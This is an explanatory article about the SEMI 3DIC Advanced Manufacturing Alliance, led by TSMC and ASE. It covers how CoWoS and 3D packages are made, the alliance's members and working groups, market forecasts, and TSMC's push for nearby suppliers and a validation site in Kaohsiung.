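# The SEMI 3DIC Advanced Manufacturing Alliance and Taiwan's advanced packaging supply chain

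## What the alliance is and why AI chips depend on packaging

The SEMI 3DIC Advanced Manufacturing Alliance (3DICAMA) is an industry group that coordinates the makers of equipment and materials for advanced semiconductor packaging. SEMI, the chip industry's international trade association, runs it. Its co-chairs, TSMC and ASE, are both Taiwanese companies. TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI processors, and ASE is the largest company that packages chips for others. The alliance began in Taipei on 9 September 2025 with 37 member companies.

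Advanced packaging means joining several chips side by side or in a stack so that they work almost as one chip. The "3DIC" in the alliance's name refers to one form of it, the 3D integrated circuit, in which chips are stacked vertically and connected through the stack. The alliance's scope is broader than 3D ICs. Wang and Chen's *TSMC and ASE form 3D IC alliance with 34 members* describes its purpose as overcoming technical, mass-production and yield problems in both 3D IC and CoWoS. CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, is TSMC's method of mounting processors and memory on a shared layer of wiring, which is then mounted on a substrate. Most large AI processors are sold in packages of this kind.

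### Foundries, OSATs and SEMI

Chip production has two stages. In the front end, a factory builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 millimeters across. In the back end, workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, then package and test them. A foundry such as TSMC does the front end for companies that design chips but own no factories, such as Nvidia. An OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company) such as ASE does the back end for other companies. Intel and Samsung do both for their own chips. A database that SEMI (2026) publishes with the research firm TechSearch International covers more than 820 back-end sites worldwide.

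Advanced packaging has blurred this division of labor. TSMC now packages many of its customers' most valuable chips itself, while ASE could already do complete CoWoS packaging and testing in 2024, according to Kang and Wu in *Advanced packaging still in short supply; production expansion spreading overseas*. The two co-chairs are therefore partners but also partly competitors, and both buy machines and materials for the same kind of work.

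SEMI is an industry association founded in 1970, and it opened its Taiwan office in 1996. It says it connects more than 4,000 companies (SEMI, 2026). It organizes the SEMICON trade shows, represents the industry to governments, sells market data and publishes technical standards, including the SECS/GEM protocols that factory software uses to exchange data with production machines. The packaging alliance is one of several it has set up in Taiwan. In September 2024, it founded a similar one for silicon photonics, the use of light to carry data between chips.

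### Why AI processors need several chips in one package

AI chips depend on packaging partly because an ordinary chip can only be so large. The machines that print circuits onto a wafer expose an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so a designer who wants more computing power than fits in that area has to join chips together.

AI chips also depend on packaging for fast access to memory. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching numbers, and it can fetch them quickly only if many short wires connect it to its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor in the same package. Each stack has more than a thousand data connections, which require wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board.

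Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026), an annual report from a French market research firm, concludes from this that the ability to combine processors, HBM, substrates and cooling into one working system now limits output. In earlier cycles, the limit was usually the supply of wafers, access to the newest manufacturing process or lithography. The report says that "the package has become the unit of compute supply". Yole sells packaging research, so it has some interest in saying this, but the list of products that use CoWoS supports the claim. 虎嗅网's *先进封装，正在接过摩尔定律的下一棒* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, names Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

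### How a CoWoS package is made

The work starts with the interposer, the thin layer of dense wiring that connects the chips inside the package. In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is silicon. A foundry makes many of them on one wafer, with copper-filled holes that run down into the silicon and later carry power and signals to the other side. Large silicon interposers are expensive, so newer versions use organic wiring for most of the area and keep silicon only where the chips exchange the most data.

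A placement machine then sets the processor chips and the HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer. Microbumps, which are solder balls tens of micrometers across, sit between each chip and the interposer, and heat melts them into joints. This step is the "chip on wafer" part of the name. Memory makers supply the HBM as finished stacks. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, told the Taipei Times and others at the alliance's launch that the company uses about 10 million HBM chips a quarter.

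Next, a liquid resin called underfill flows into the gaps around the microbumps and hardens. It spreads the stress created when the chips and interposer heat up and expand by different amounts. A second resin, the encapsulant, fills the spaces between the chips, so the wafer and everything on it become one solid disc.

The disc is still too thick, so a machine grinds silicon off the back of the interposer until the copper in the holes is exposed. A temporary support holds the disc flat during grinding, which leaves the interposer roughly a tenth of a millimeter thick. Other machines then add larger solder bumps to the exposed copper, and a saw cuts the disc into separate units while adhesive tape holds them in place.

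Each unit then goes onto a substrate (the "on substrate" in the name), a larger board with coarser wiring that spreads the connections far enough apart to fit a circuit board. More underfill goes in, and a metal lid or frame keeps the package from bending and helps carry off heat. Electrical tests follow. Much of the inspection happens earlier, between the steps, because a hollow spot in the resin or a cracked joint is invisible from outside. Factories look for these faults with X-rays and with acoustic scanning, which works like medical ultrasound. The alliance's application form, which SEMI (2026) issued in August 2026, lists common rules for both techniques among the group's aims.

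A fault at any of these steps can ruin the whole package, including chips that worked before assembly. The share of finished packages that work is the yield. Suppose a package holds two processor chips and eight HBM stacks, and each one goes on correctly 99 percent of the time. All ten go on correctly in only about 90 percent of packages (0.99¹⁰), before counting faults in later steps. Jun He said TSMC needs a yield above 90 percent to avoid financial losses. A new machine or resin therefore has to pass qualification, the tests that come before any use in production. A new line then goes through its ramp, the period from installation to full output.

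### How 3D stacking differs

Engineers call CoWoS "2.5D" packaging because the main chips lie next to each other on the interposer. In a 3D IC, one chip sits directly on top of another, so signals travel a much shorter distance. HBM is already a 3D structure. For processors, TSMC has a separate stacking technology called SoIC, which uses hybrid bonding. In this process, machines polish two surfaces almost perfectly flat and press them together so that copper joins copper without solder.

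Hybrid bonding packs connections more densely than microbumps do. 虎嗅网 reported that Intel's version places them less than 10 micrometers apart and fits about ten times as many into the same area. The process also tolerates far less error, since the surfaces must be flat to within nanometers and a single speck of dust can ruin a wafer. Heat is another problem because a chip in the middle of a stack has no direct path to the cooler.

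The two approaches can be combined, as in AMD's MI300, where processor chips are stacked by hybrid bonding and the stacks sit beside HBM on a CoWoS interposer. Suppliers that serve one approach often serve the other, which helps explain why a group named after 3D IC also deals with CoWoS.

### The founding

The Taipei Times reported at the launch that the alliance was "first proposed last year", meaning 2024, but did not say who proposed it or in what month. SEMI's publicity from that year shows the same companies working together. *Advanced packaging is in high demand* (2024), SEMI's preview of that September's SEMICON Taiwan show, announced that TSMC and ASE would lead the first "3D IC/CoWoS for AI Summit". The preview does not mention an alliance, but it says the show would have more than 40 exhibitors with CoWoS-related products, all of them possible members.

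SEMI publicly announced the alliance on 3 July 2025. In *Advanced Packaging on the Rise* (2025), it promised to launch the alliance at SEMICON Taiwan 2025 and linked it to demand for AI, the restructuring of global supply chains and geopolitical tension.

The alliance launched on 9 September, the day before the exhibition halls opened. (SEMI's English release also bears the date 11 September, but the reporter 魏 covered the founding for a Taiwanese financial news site on the 9th.) SEMI (2025) named Jun He of TSMC and Mike Hung, a senior vice president at ASE, as co-chairs. Jun He was still co-chair a year later, according to 三立新聞網's *台灣3DIC先進封裝聯盟 圓形轉方形趨勢* (2026), a report on the 2026 summit.

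SEMI says on its page about the alliance that it initiated the project together with TSMC and ASE. The Taipei Times reported that TSMC launched it because the company needed to work closely with suppliers in Taiwan. The two accounts are compatible, because a trade association can bring competitors together more easily than a single large customer can.

Chao-Chung Kuo, who heads the Department of Industrial Technology at Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, spoke at the ceremony about the alliance's importance for the island's packaging industry. SEMI's release mentions no public funding and no seat for the ministry. When SEMI founded a separate alliance for semiconductor materials in August 2026, Kuo promised government support for listing critical materials, finding gaps in supply and setting up a warning system, according to *SEMI半導體材料聯盟成立 串聯全球資源強化半導體材料供應鏈競爭力* (蘇, 2026).

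### The four tasks

SEMI gave the alliance four tasks at the launch. An English summary by a Taiwanese law firm, TIPLO's *TSMC and ASE lead the formation of 3DIC Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Alliance* (2025), sets them out as follows:

- On collaboration, the alliance connects companies along the supply chain so that they share innovations and experience across technical fields.
- On supply-chain resilience and industrial support, it strengthens local manufacturing and links it to resources abroad.
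- On standards, it writes specifications for materials, processes and design, and helps manufacturers and suppliers to adopt them.
- On technology and quality, it promotes joint research to raise efficiency and yield, works on heat and on the connections between chips, and improves testing, software, automation and the communication interfaces of machines.

Only the resilience task openly concerns localization, which here means that Taiwanese or foreign firms develop, make or service equipment and materials in Taiwan. TIPLO's summary refers to "local manufacturing", while SEMI's own page refers to "local support capabilities" and regional service capacity. A foreign toolmaker could provide such support and service by stationing engineers near TSMC's factories while still building its machines at home.

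The standards task also supports localization, though less visibly. According to SEMI's 2026 application form, the standards working group aims to raise the technical level of domestic 3D IC equipment suppliers in areas such as automated control, data processing and information security. Common standards probably matter most to smaller suppliers. A factory can more easily connect a Taiwanese machine, and so try it, if it exchanges data in the same format as its foreign rivals. None of the four tasks requires members to buy from Taiwanese suppliers or build a packaging line.

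### The market forecasts

To show why the alliance was needed, SEMI cited a Yole forecast that the advanced packaging market would grow from US$38 billion in 2024 to US$79 billion in 2030. Yole Group's *Advanced Packaging Market Set to Reach $79.4 Billion by 2030* (2025) gives the same figure for 2030 but puts the 2024 market at US$46 billion. Yole raised its outlook the next year in its *Advanced Packaging Market Monitor* (2026).

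| Forecast | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, citing Yole, 2025 | $38 billion (2024) | $79 billion (2030) | 12.7% |
| Yole Group, 2025 | $46 billion (2024) | $79.4 billion (2030) | 9.5% |
| Yole Group, 2026 | $54 billion (2025) | more than $100 billion (2031) | 12.4% |

The $38 billion figure looks too low. Yole's 2026 monitor puts the market at $54 billion in 2025, up about 18 percent, which implies roughly $46 billion for 2024. SEMI may have used an older edition or a narrower market definition. Either way, the doubling SEMI announced is partly due to the low starting figure.

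Reports of the 2026 revision also differ. *첨단 반도체 패키징 시장 5년 뒤 1000억달러 돌파* (권, 2026) and Saroha's conference slides (2026) both put the 2031 market at about $109 billion, in line with the monitor, while 虎嗅网 gave more than $120 billion. All of these figures imply that the market will roughly double in six years.

These totals cover much more than AI, including packages for phones and, within the 2.5D and 3D category, stacked flash memory and camera sensors. That category is growing fastest, by 17 percent a year in Saroha's slides and 21 percent in 권's article. Companies that sell packaging machines depend more directly on their customers' investment than on packaging revenue. Yole Group put capital spending on advanced packaging at nearly $17 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by about 40 percent in 2026.

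## Members, admission and working groups

Most of the alliance's members sell the machines and materials that this spending pays for. The longest list of launch members, which 魏 published on the day of the founding, has 28 names besides TSMC and ASE. The table groups the best-known by what they supply.

| Product | Taiwanese members | Foreign members |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-process tools (cleaning, etching and stripping with liquids) | Grand Process Technology, Scientech | |
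| Etching, deposition and coating | | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Grinding and cutting | | DISCO (Japan) |
| Placing and bonding chips | GMM | Besi (Netherlands) |
| Dispensing and hardening resins | All Ring (dispensers), AblePrint (pressure ovens), C Sun (ovens) | Nordson (US; dispensers) |
| Inspection and test | Chroma (test systems), WinWay (test sockets), Utechzone (optical inspection) | Zeiss (Germany; X-ray microscopes), Nordson (X-ray and acoustic scanners) |
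| Substrates | Unimicron | |
| Chemicals and resins | Everlight Chemical (photoresists), Eternal (encapsulants) | |
| Automation | Delta (controls and power supplies), Advantech (industrial computers) | |

All of these products are used in the CoWoS process. Wet-process tools, for example, wash away the residue that soldering leaves between the microbumps, because underfill sticks poorly to a dirty surface. AblePrint's ovens harden the underfill under pressure, which squeezes out air bubbles. The Taipei Times (2025) described the company as a specialist in key equipment for CoWoS and similar packaging.

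The seven foreign members serve some of the most demanding steps. Lam's machines etch deep holes into silicon and fill them with copper, DISCO's grind wafers thin, and Besi's do hybrid bonding. Some members compete directly. All Ring and Nordson both sell dispensers, and GMM and Besi both sell chip-placement machines.

SEMI named only eight suppliers in its English release, all Taiwanese. That may be why Dean Freeman, an analyst writing for the packaging news site 3D InCites, called the initial group "very Taiwan-focused". Freeman also listed twelve companies "thought to be participating", including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Only two of them, Lam and Utechzone, appear on 魏's list, so the other ten are best treated as guesses.

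### How many members

SEMI and 魏 put the membership at 37, while Wang and Chen put it at 34. SEMI's release does not explain the difference. Leaving out the two co-chairs would only reduce 37 to 35, so a few companies may have signed up late. SEMI's English wording is also ambiguous, since an alliance co-chaired by TSMC and ASE and "joined by 37 leading companies" could have 39 members. 魏 gives 37 as the total, so at least seven members are missing from the published list.

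The size of the alliance in 2026 is unclear. SEMI's web page about the group, *3DIC Advanced Manufacturing Alliance*, announced that general membership would open that year but gives no member count.

### Core and general members

SEMI's application form of August 2026 offers two kinds of membership, core and general. Core members have all the rights of general members and can take part in the working groups. The form refers to companies already "designated" as core members, presumably the founders. Any other company can apply for either kind or both.

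The alliance reviews applications once a quarter and judges those for core and general membership separately. A company that applies only for core membership and fails does not automatically become a general member. Every member must belong to SEMI. A company outside SEMI can apply first and join SEMI after passing the review, but its alliance membership takes effect only once it has joined.

The categories on the form are much broader than the launch list. Besides toolmakers and material suppliers, they include chip designers, software companies, consultants, universities and research institutes.

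Applicants must disclose a good deal about themselves:

- their capital, annual revenue and total number of employees
- the number of technical staff they have in Taiwan, by function and level of education
- their three strongest products and any unique technology
- their products for advanced packaging
- their main customers
- what they hope to get from the alliance and what they can contribute

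The staffing question bears on localization, since one of its categories is field engineers, who install and repair machines at the customer's factory.

The benefits of membership are less definite. Applicants confirm that they have read a draft describing the alliance, but SEMI calls it an early explanatory document and says a future formal charter will determine members' actual rights and duties. Companies that applied in August 2026 therefore did so before the final rules existed.

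### The standards group

The form describes three working groups, which SEMI calls Special Interest Groups. A core member can join at most two, including any the alliance has already assigned it to. The member also names a representative for each group and describes that person's degree and experience, so that the group's leaders can judge whether the representative can discuss technical matters on the company's behalf.

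The standards group works on automation, data and security in Taiwanese machines. It also plans an exchange where members share methods for automating machines and protecting them from attack, and it helps members adopt new SEMI standards.

SEMI writes standards through a separate system of committees, and the work of one committee shows what a packaging standard might cover. On 14 August 2025, less than four weeks before the alliance's launch, that committee's Taiwan chapter set up a task force on automated handling. According to SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form (TFOF)* (2025), the task force will define the dimensions, sensor positions and communication protocols of the trays and transfer systems that carry large packages between machines. Without such rules, a tray that fits one company's dispenser may not fit another company's oven, and the factory then has to pay for an adapter.

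SEMI's *3D Packaging & Integration Taiwan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) records the task force's first project, a guide for trays that hold packages measuring 380 by 380 millimeters. A TSMC employee proposed it, an ASE employee seconded it, and the chapter approved it 11 to 0. All Ring, Delta and the American inspection company KLA also attended. The previous minutes on the agenda were from September 2022, so the chapter had apparently not met for almost three years.

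SEMI's *Charter of Global 3D Packaging and Integration Committee* states that compliance with these standards is voluntary. In practice, a standard becomes hard to avoid once large customers ask for it.

SEMI E187, a cybersecurity standard for factory equipment, is a possible example. Production machines contain computers, and malware on a new machine can spread through a factory's network. SEMI published E187 in January 2022 as the first international standard that SEMI Taiwan had led the development of (SEMI, 2022). It covers operating systems, secure data transmission, protection against malware and unauthorized access, and logging. James Tu, TSMC's head of corporate information security, told SEMI that "TSMC took the lead in promoting" the standard. Buyers can require compliance in their purchase contracts.

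Equipment makers can now also have their machines certified under the Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026). An accredited laboratory tests the machine, and a separate body decides whether to issue a three-year certificate. SEMI and the government agency own the scheme but may not influence these decisions. They can see test results only in aggregated or non-confidential form, unless the applicant agrees to more. Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, went further, telling TaiwanPlus that "we require all manufacturers" in the chip supply chain to meet certain cybersecurity standards.

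E187 is older than the alliance, and the application form mentions information security but not E187. Still, SEMI (2025) announced the launch of E187 certification and the alliance together, and E187 fits the alliance's task of helping members adopt SEMI standards.

### The packaging process group

This group works on materials and machines. It wants new materials to be compatible with those that foundries and OSATs already use in production (the "process of record"). The form lists polyimides and photoresists (used to insulate and pattern the wiring), underfill and encapsulants, adhesive tapes, and etching chemicals.

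Compatibility matters because these materials touch each other. An underfill must stick to the polyimide beneath it and survive the heat of later soldering, while a tape must come off without leaving glue on the copper. A better underfill that works only with a different polyimide would force the factory to qualify two materials instead of one. A supplier that starts from the process of record can offer a replacement for one material without changing the rest of the line. The group also intends to cover the needs of next-generation packages, for which some of today's materials may be inadequate.

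The group's goals for machines are more automation, real-time monitoring, better software integration, stable operation and higher throughput. It also wants standard procedures for controlling changes. If a toolmaker replaces a machine's pump or updates its software without telling the factory, the machine may start to behave differently after it has passed qualification, and engineers can spend weeks looking for the cause.

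### The metrology and inspection group

The metrology (measurement) group's first aim is to set common criteria for hidden defects, so that two factories looking at the same X-ray image or ultrasound scan reach the same verdict. X-rays show missing solder well but pass almost unchanged through a very thin gap between two layers, while ultrasound bounces off such a gap strongly.

Common criteria help only if different machines give the same measurements for the same piece. The group therefore plans to provide "golden samples", reference pieces with known properties.

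Suppose the group joins two pieces of blank silicon with underfill and builds hollow spots into the resin. A very precise instrument measures their widths as 20, 50 and 100 micrometers. The sample is then scanned with two acoustic scanners. Scanner A measures the larger two spots as 55 and 110 micrometers, which is 10 percent too high, and Scanner B measures them as 45 and 90, which is 10 percent too low.

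Suppose a factory rejects any package with a hollow spot wider than 50 micrometers. If the spot is 48 micrometers wide, scanner A reads 52.8 and the factory rejects a good package, while scanner B reads 43.2 and the package passes. If the spot is 54 micrometers wide, scanner B reads 48.6 and a bad package passes. Engineers can use the sample to correct both scanners, dividing A's readings by 1.1 and B's by 0.9 so that they match.

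If B does not detect the smallest spot on the sample, which is 20 micrometers, no correction will help, and the factory cannot use B to look for faults that small. Measuring the sample again every week would also show whether a scanner's readings drift.

Shared samples could help smaller suppliers in particular. A Taiwanese scanner maker could use them to show that its machine matches a Zeiss or Nordson model without needing a customer's confidential package. The form lists comparison between machines as one purpose of the samples, but does not mention this benefit to smaller suppliers.

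The group's third aim is to trace defects from wafer to package. A wafer map records each chip's position on the wafer and its test results. If the packaging factory links that record to the package's serial number, engineers can look for patterns among failures. If ten failed packages all contain processors from the edge of the same wafer, the problem is probably in the front end, but if all ten passed through the same dispenser, it is probably in the back end. When TSMC makes the wafer and ASE assembles the package, the two companies' software must describe chips and positions in the same way so that the record can pass between them. The group also wants to connect inspection machines to factory software and use deep learning to recognize defects.

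### The group leaders and the system integrators

Three directors from TSMC and three from ASE lead the groups. The agenda for SEMICON Taiwan's *3DIC Global Summit* on 1 September 2026 lists Filo Chang, Chien-Fan Chen and Louie Huang of ASE and J.R. Pai, Ming-Da Cheng and Zhihua Zou of TSMC. The names alternate between the companies, which suggests that each group has one leader from each, but the agenda does not show who leads which group.

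Zou probably helps lead the metrology group. According to SEMICON Taiwan's *SEMI 3DIC Advance Manufacturing Alliance SIG Leaders Sharing*, Zou heads TSMC's metrology division for advanced packaging and oversees measurement in mass production, including CoWoS and SoIC. Before joining TSMC in 2023, Zou spent about two decades at Intel working on packaging measurement and hybrid bonding.

At the same conference, Jun He announced that the alliance was formally admitting system integrators, the companies that build servers and other complete systems from chips. 三立新聞網 reported that the alliance did this because AI chips now combine processors and memory so tightly that technical verification is incomplete unless system integrators take part early. A package may pass every test at the packaging factory and still bend or overheat under a cooler in a full server rack. William Lin, chief executive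 of the server maker Wiwynn, joined Jun He on a panel that afternoon, although it is unclear from the agenda whether Wiwynn has become a member.

### Two customers in charge of their suppliers

No supplier is among the co-chairs or the listed group leaders, with good reason. TSMC and ASE know which faults cost them the most, and only they can decide whether to use a new machine or resin. A supplier that has to satisfy both would save time if the two companies agreed on a test method or a tray size. Doris Hsu, who chairs the wafer maker GlobalWafers, made a similar case for SEMI's newer materials alliance, telling 蘇 that companies should define requirements together from the start of research and not wait until a process is fixed.

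The arrangement also carries risks, though these are inferences from the alliance's structure, not complaints from suppliers. One risk is to confidentiality, because an equipment maker may also sell to Intel, Samsung or the American OSAT Amkor, which compete with TSMC or ASE. The form says that the alliance will use customer lists only to review applications and match companies with groups, and will not disclose them without permission. But it does not say who reviews the applications, and it bases the promise partly on the alliance's charter, which was not yet final. Suppliers also have to be careful about what they reveal to each other. All Ring, for example, is unlikely to discuss its next dispenser in front of Nordson.

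The other risk is to competition. Two large buyers that meet regularly could compare suppliers' prices or delivery dates, or settle on a specification that only a favored supplier can meet. SEMI's standards committee has some protection against this. It opened its August 2025 meeting with reminders about antitrust and intellectual property, and it publishes its votes. Even there, TSMC employees proposed all three items of new business and made up about a third of the listed attendees. The alliance's application form contains no antitrust rules, although the draft charter may.

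Suppliers may not feel free to stay out of the alliance. Jun He is also their customer, and at the 2026 conference he made an audience full of equipment makers laugh by saying he had not come to press them to deliver their machines.

The rivalry between TSMC and ASE limits what the groups can do, because neither company has much reason to reveal its best process recipes to the other. The groups will therefore probably make the most progress on trays, data formats and reference samples, which members can share without giving away how they make a package.

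### Related alliances

TSMC already had its own 3D IC alliance, the 3DFabric Alliance, which it launched in October 2022 to help customers design chips for its packaging technologies (TSMC, 2022). Partners get early access to these technologies so they can prepare their products in parallel. They include design software suppliers, memory makers, substrate makers and test companies. Two of them, ASE and Unimicron, also belong to 3DICAMA. The 3DFabric Alliance serves TSMC's technology and focuses mainly on design, while 3DICAMA covers factory machines and materials and gives ASE a leadership role equal to TSMC's.

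SEMI's silicon photonics alliance is the most similar to 3DICAMA. TSMC and ASE co-chair it too, and it also has three working groups. Focus Taiwan reported that it started with more than 30 companies, and by April 2025 SEMI counted over 110. It launched its working groups that month, seven months after its founding. 3DICAMA was slower to organize, and its application form still described its three groups as planned eleven months after its launch.

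The materials alliance that SEMI founded in August 2026 overlaps with 3DICAMA's packaging process group. 三立新聞網's *重磅出擊！SEMI半導體材料聯盟成軍 400家大廠集結* (2026) reported that it would link more than 400 materials companies. Its co-chairs come from ASE, the memory maker Micron and GlobalWafers. GlobalWafers sells wafers to chipmakers, so SEMI has let a supplier help lead an alliance.

Suppliers run the TSS alliance. Gudeng, which makes the sealed pods that carry wafers around a factory, started it with eight Taiwanese companies to sell to and service customers in the United States. The Taipei Times reported in March 2025 that about ten more, including AblePrint, were preparing a second venture. *How an alliance of Taiwanese chip suppliers cracked Intel's supply chain* (Huang, 2026) reports that the alliance had 18 small and medium-sized members by June 2026 and was planning a third group. The alliance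 had also won business from Intel, one of TSMC's competitors.

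## How nearby suppliers are meant to speed up a new packaging line

At the alliance's launch in September 2025, Jun He argued for localization mainly as a way to save time. He said TSMC's customers used to upgrade their AI chips every two to three years but now do so almost every year. The process from chip design to mass production therefore has to fit into one year, the Taipei Times reported.

Packaging machines take months to build and install, so TSMC has had to buy and install them before the chip design was final. Jun He said about half of chip development is complete several months before mass production begins. Once the customer settles the rest, some machines no longer suit the product, and engineers have to modify them.

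Suppose TSMC orders a resin dispenser for a package with eight HBM stacks, and its customer then decides on twelve. The package is larger and the resin has farther to flow, so the dispenser needs a new needle path, different heating and perhaps a wider tray. If the supplier's developers work an hour's drive away, they can watch the first trial, rewrite the software that evening and try again the next day. With developers in Europe, a field engineer has to describe the fault or ship samples, then wait for an answer. The change may also affect the oven that hardens the resin, in which case a second supplier has to make corrections too.

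In this argument, a supplier's distance matters more than its nationality. Jun He wanted research and development teams from both local and global suppliers to work alongside TSMC's production teams from an early stage. Repair technicians alone would not be enough, because many of the changes affect a machine's design or software.

Foreign materials suppliers can move closer too. Fujifilm opened a new electronic materials plant in Hsinchu on 1 December 2026. According to DIGITIMES's *台灣富士電子材料新竹新廠竣工 台積電章勳明喻「板前料理」加速研發量產* (2026), a TSMC vice president said the arrangement would speed up development and production, and compared it to a restaurant counter where the chef cooks in front of the guests.

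Taiwanese toolmakers have more opportunity in packaging than in wafer production, where TSMC depends largely on foreign machines. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025) cites industry sources who attribute this to TSMC having invented CoWoS itself.

### From seven quarters to three

Reports of Jun He's speech give two different measures of how much faster TSMC has become. The Taipei Times reported that ramping from zero to peak output takes three quarters, 30 percent less time than before, which implies that it used to take about 4.3 quarters (3 ÷ 0.7). TrendForce, summarizing a Liberty Times report, said the time from final design to mass production fell from seven quarters to three, a cut of 57 percent.

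Both accounts give a period of three quarters, but in one it starts with an empty line and in the other with a finished design. One reporter may have applied the figure to the wrong interval, but both accounts could be right if TSMC starts the ramp as soon as the design is final.

At the 2026 summit, Jun He described the change as a move from serial to parallel development. 三立新聞網 quoted him as saying that the industry had advanced by about one technology generation a year for three years, and that companies could no longer finish one step before starting the next. The two timelines below show the difference using TrendForce's totals of 7 quarters and 3 quarters, but the division into steps is only an illustration. Negative numbers are quarters before the design is final.

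**Steps in series**

| Step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the chip | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | | | | |
| Order and build machines | | | | ■ | ■ | | | | | |
| Install and qualify them | | | | | | ■ | ■ | | | |
| Adjust them and raise output | | | | | | | | ■ | ■ | ■ |

**Steps in parallel**

| Step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
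| Design the chip | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | |
| Order and build machines | ■ | ■ | | | | |
| Install and qualify them | | | ■ | ■ | | |
| Adjust them and raise output | | | | ■ | ■ | ■ |

Every step takes as long in the second timeline as in the first, so all the time saved comes from overlapping them. Nearby suppliers matter most in quarter 1, when the installed machines are first used with the final design. If corrections take too long, the production ramp is delayed and much of the saving is lost. TSMC also takes on the new risk of having paid for machines that the final design does not need.

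The reported speed-up is therefore weak evidence for the effect of localization alone, since ordering machines earlier could account for most of it. The alliance cannot have caused the speed-up, because Jun He was describing TSMC's experience over the three years before the alliance launched.

The need for engineers is still growing. Brown (2026) reported in *TSMC Symposium* that TSMC had 18 wafer and packaging plants under construction or just begun in May 2026, five of them only for advanced packaging. A supplier that serves several of these plants may have to support several production ramps at once.

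三立新聞網 also mentioned a phased plan for 2026 to 2028 to solve six problems with chiplets (small chips designed to work together in one package), including warping, cost and yield. The article's summary credits the plan only to "the industry", which is too vague to count as a commitment by TSMC or the alliance.

### Where the time goes in qualification

A new machine or material has to pass qualification before it can help with any of this. The details differ between factories, but the usual order is roughly as follows:

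1. The supplier runs trials in its own laboratory on blank silicon or dummy chips.
2. It sends a demonstration machine or a batch of material to the customer, whose engineers look for settings that work with the rest of the line.
3. The factory builds test packages, exposes them to heat, damp and sudden changes of temperature, and then checks them for cracks and failed connections.
4. The factory makes small batches of real products and compares the yield with that of its existing process. The company that designed the chip may also have to approve the change.
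5. The supplier shows that further machines or batches behave like the first.

A common aging test keeps packages hot for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, and having a supplier nearby does not shorten it. Nearby suppliers can save time mainly between tests, when engineers have to find and fix the cause of a failure.

Suppose a new underfill fails a six-week aging test twice and passes the third time. The three tests take 18 weeks. If each correction takes four weeks because samples and new batches have to cross an ocean, the total is 26 weeks. If a nearby laboratory can make each correction in a day or two, the total falls to between 18 and 19 weeks, almost 30 percent less. Saving more time would require fewer failed tests, which is a reason to involve the supplier before the package design is fixed.

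Some faults in packaging machines appear only after qualification. Jun He said that in the past, the machines could still need adjustment after mass production had begun, which was a burden on both TSMC and its suppliers (林, 2026, *台積電進駐高雄白埔園區 先進封裝設備供應鏈再升級*). While engineers adjust a machine, the line may produce less or turn out faulty packages.

A new packaging format takes much longer. TSMC is developing CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TechNews' *供應鏈已提供產品與耗材，台積電 CoPoS 先進封裝進入核心測試階段* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, reported in June that TSMC had obtained the materials and started validating the line and its machines. The first demonstration machines went to VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary, according to DIGITIMES's *台積首波CoPoS設備Demo機進駐采鈺 全球設備鏈拚驗證* (2026).

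In *TSMC*, the analyst newsletter SEMIVISION (2025) expected volume production of CoPoS to begin only around 2029 or 2030. If that is right, suppliers began validation about three years before they could expect large orders. The three-quarter ramp, by contrast, applies to new lines for a process that TSMC already knows well.

### The Baipu test site

On 1 September 2026, Jun He announced at the alliance's summit that TSMC would build a site to test machines and materials in the Baipu Industrial Park in Kaohsiung, southern Taiwan. 三立新聞網 reported that TSMC plans two buildings on 3 hectares, with small cleanrooms and laboratories. One building will be a validation laboratory and the other a training center, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan breaks ground on advanced packaging industrial park* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

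The central feature is a small working line, which TSMC calls a Mini-Loop, with the key stations of processes such as CoWoS. TSMC is encouraging suppliers to set up their own laboratories in the same building. If a machine or resin failed on the line, its developers could correct it a few floors away, and 林 reported that TSMC hopes to cut the time for such adjustments from weeks or months to hours. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed research body, would provide independent certification.

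TSMC also hopes to cut validation to less than a year, which suggests that it often takes longer today. Even validation that meets this target could take longer than the three quarters of a ramp, so a supplier would have to start testing at Baipu well before TSMC needs the machine for a particular line.

A shared line would help small suppliers most, because few of them could afford to build one. Jun He said that back-end toolmakers have 6.5 percent of the revenue of the world's five largest makers of wafer-factory equipment, and 5.4 percent of their research spending. They therefore spend about a sixth less on research, relative to sales, than those five companies, even though packaging now requires some of the precision and automation of the front end.

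#### What the 25 to 50 percent measures

TSMC expects the site to make validation 25 to 50 percent more efficient, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026). This is not a forecast of packaging output. Jun He gave no baseline, and the figure has at least two possible meanings. If TSMC expects to complete 25 to 50 percent more validations in the same time, one that now takes 12 months would take 8 to 9.6 months. If it expects each validation to take 25 to 50 percent less time, the same one would take 6 to 9 months.

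#### Whose project it is

Baipu is almost certainly the "physical validation platform" that 三立新聞網 mentioned in its report on the summit. In the same speech, Jun He announced the Baipu site as a platform where toolmakers could test hardware and software before mass production.

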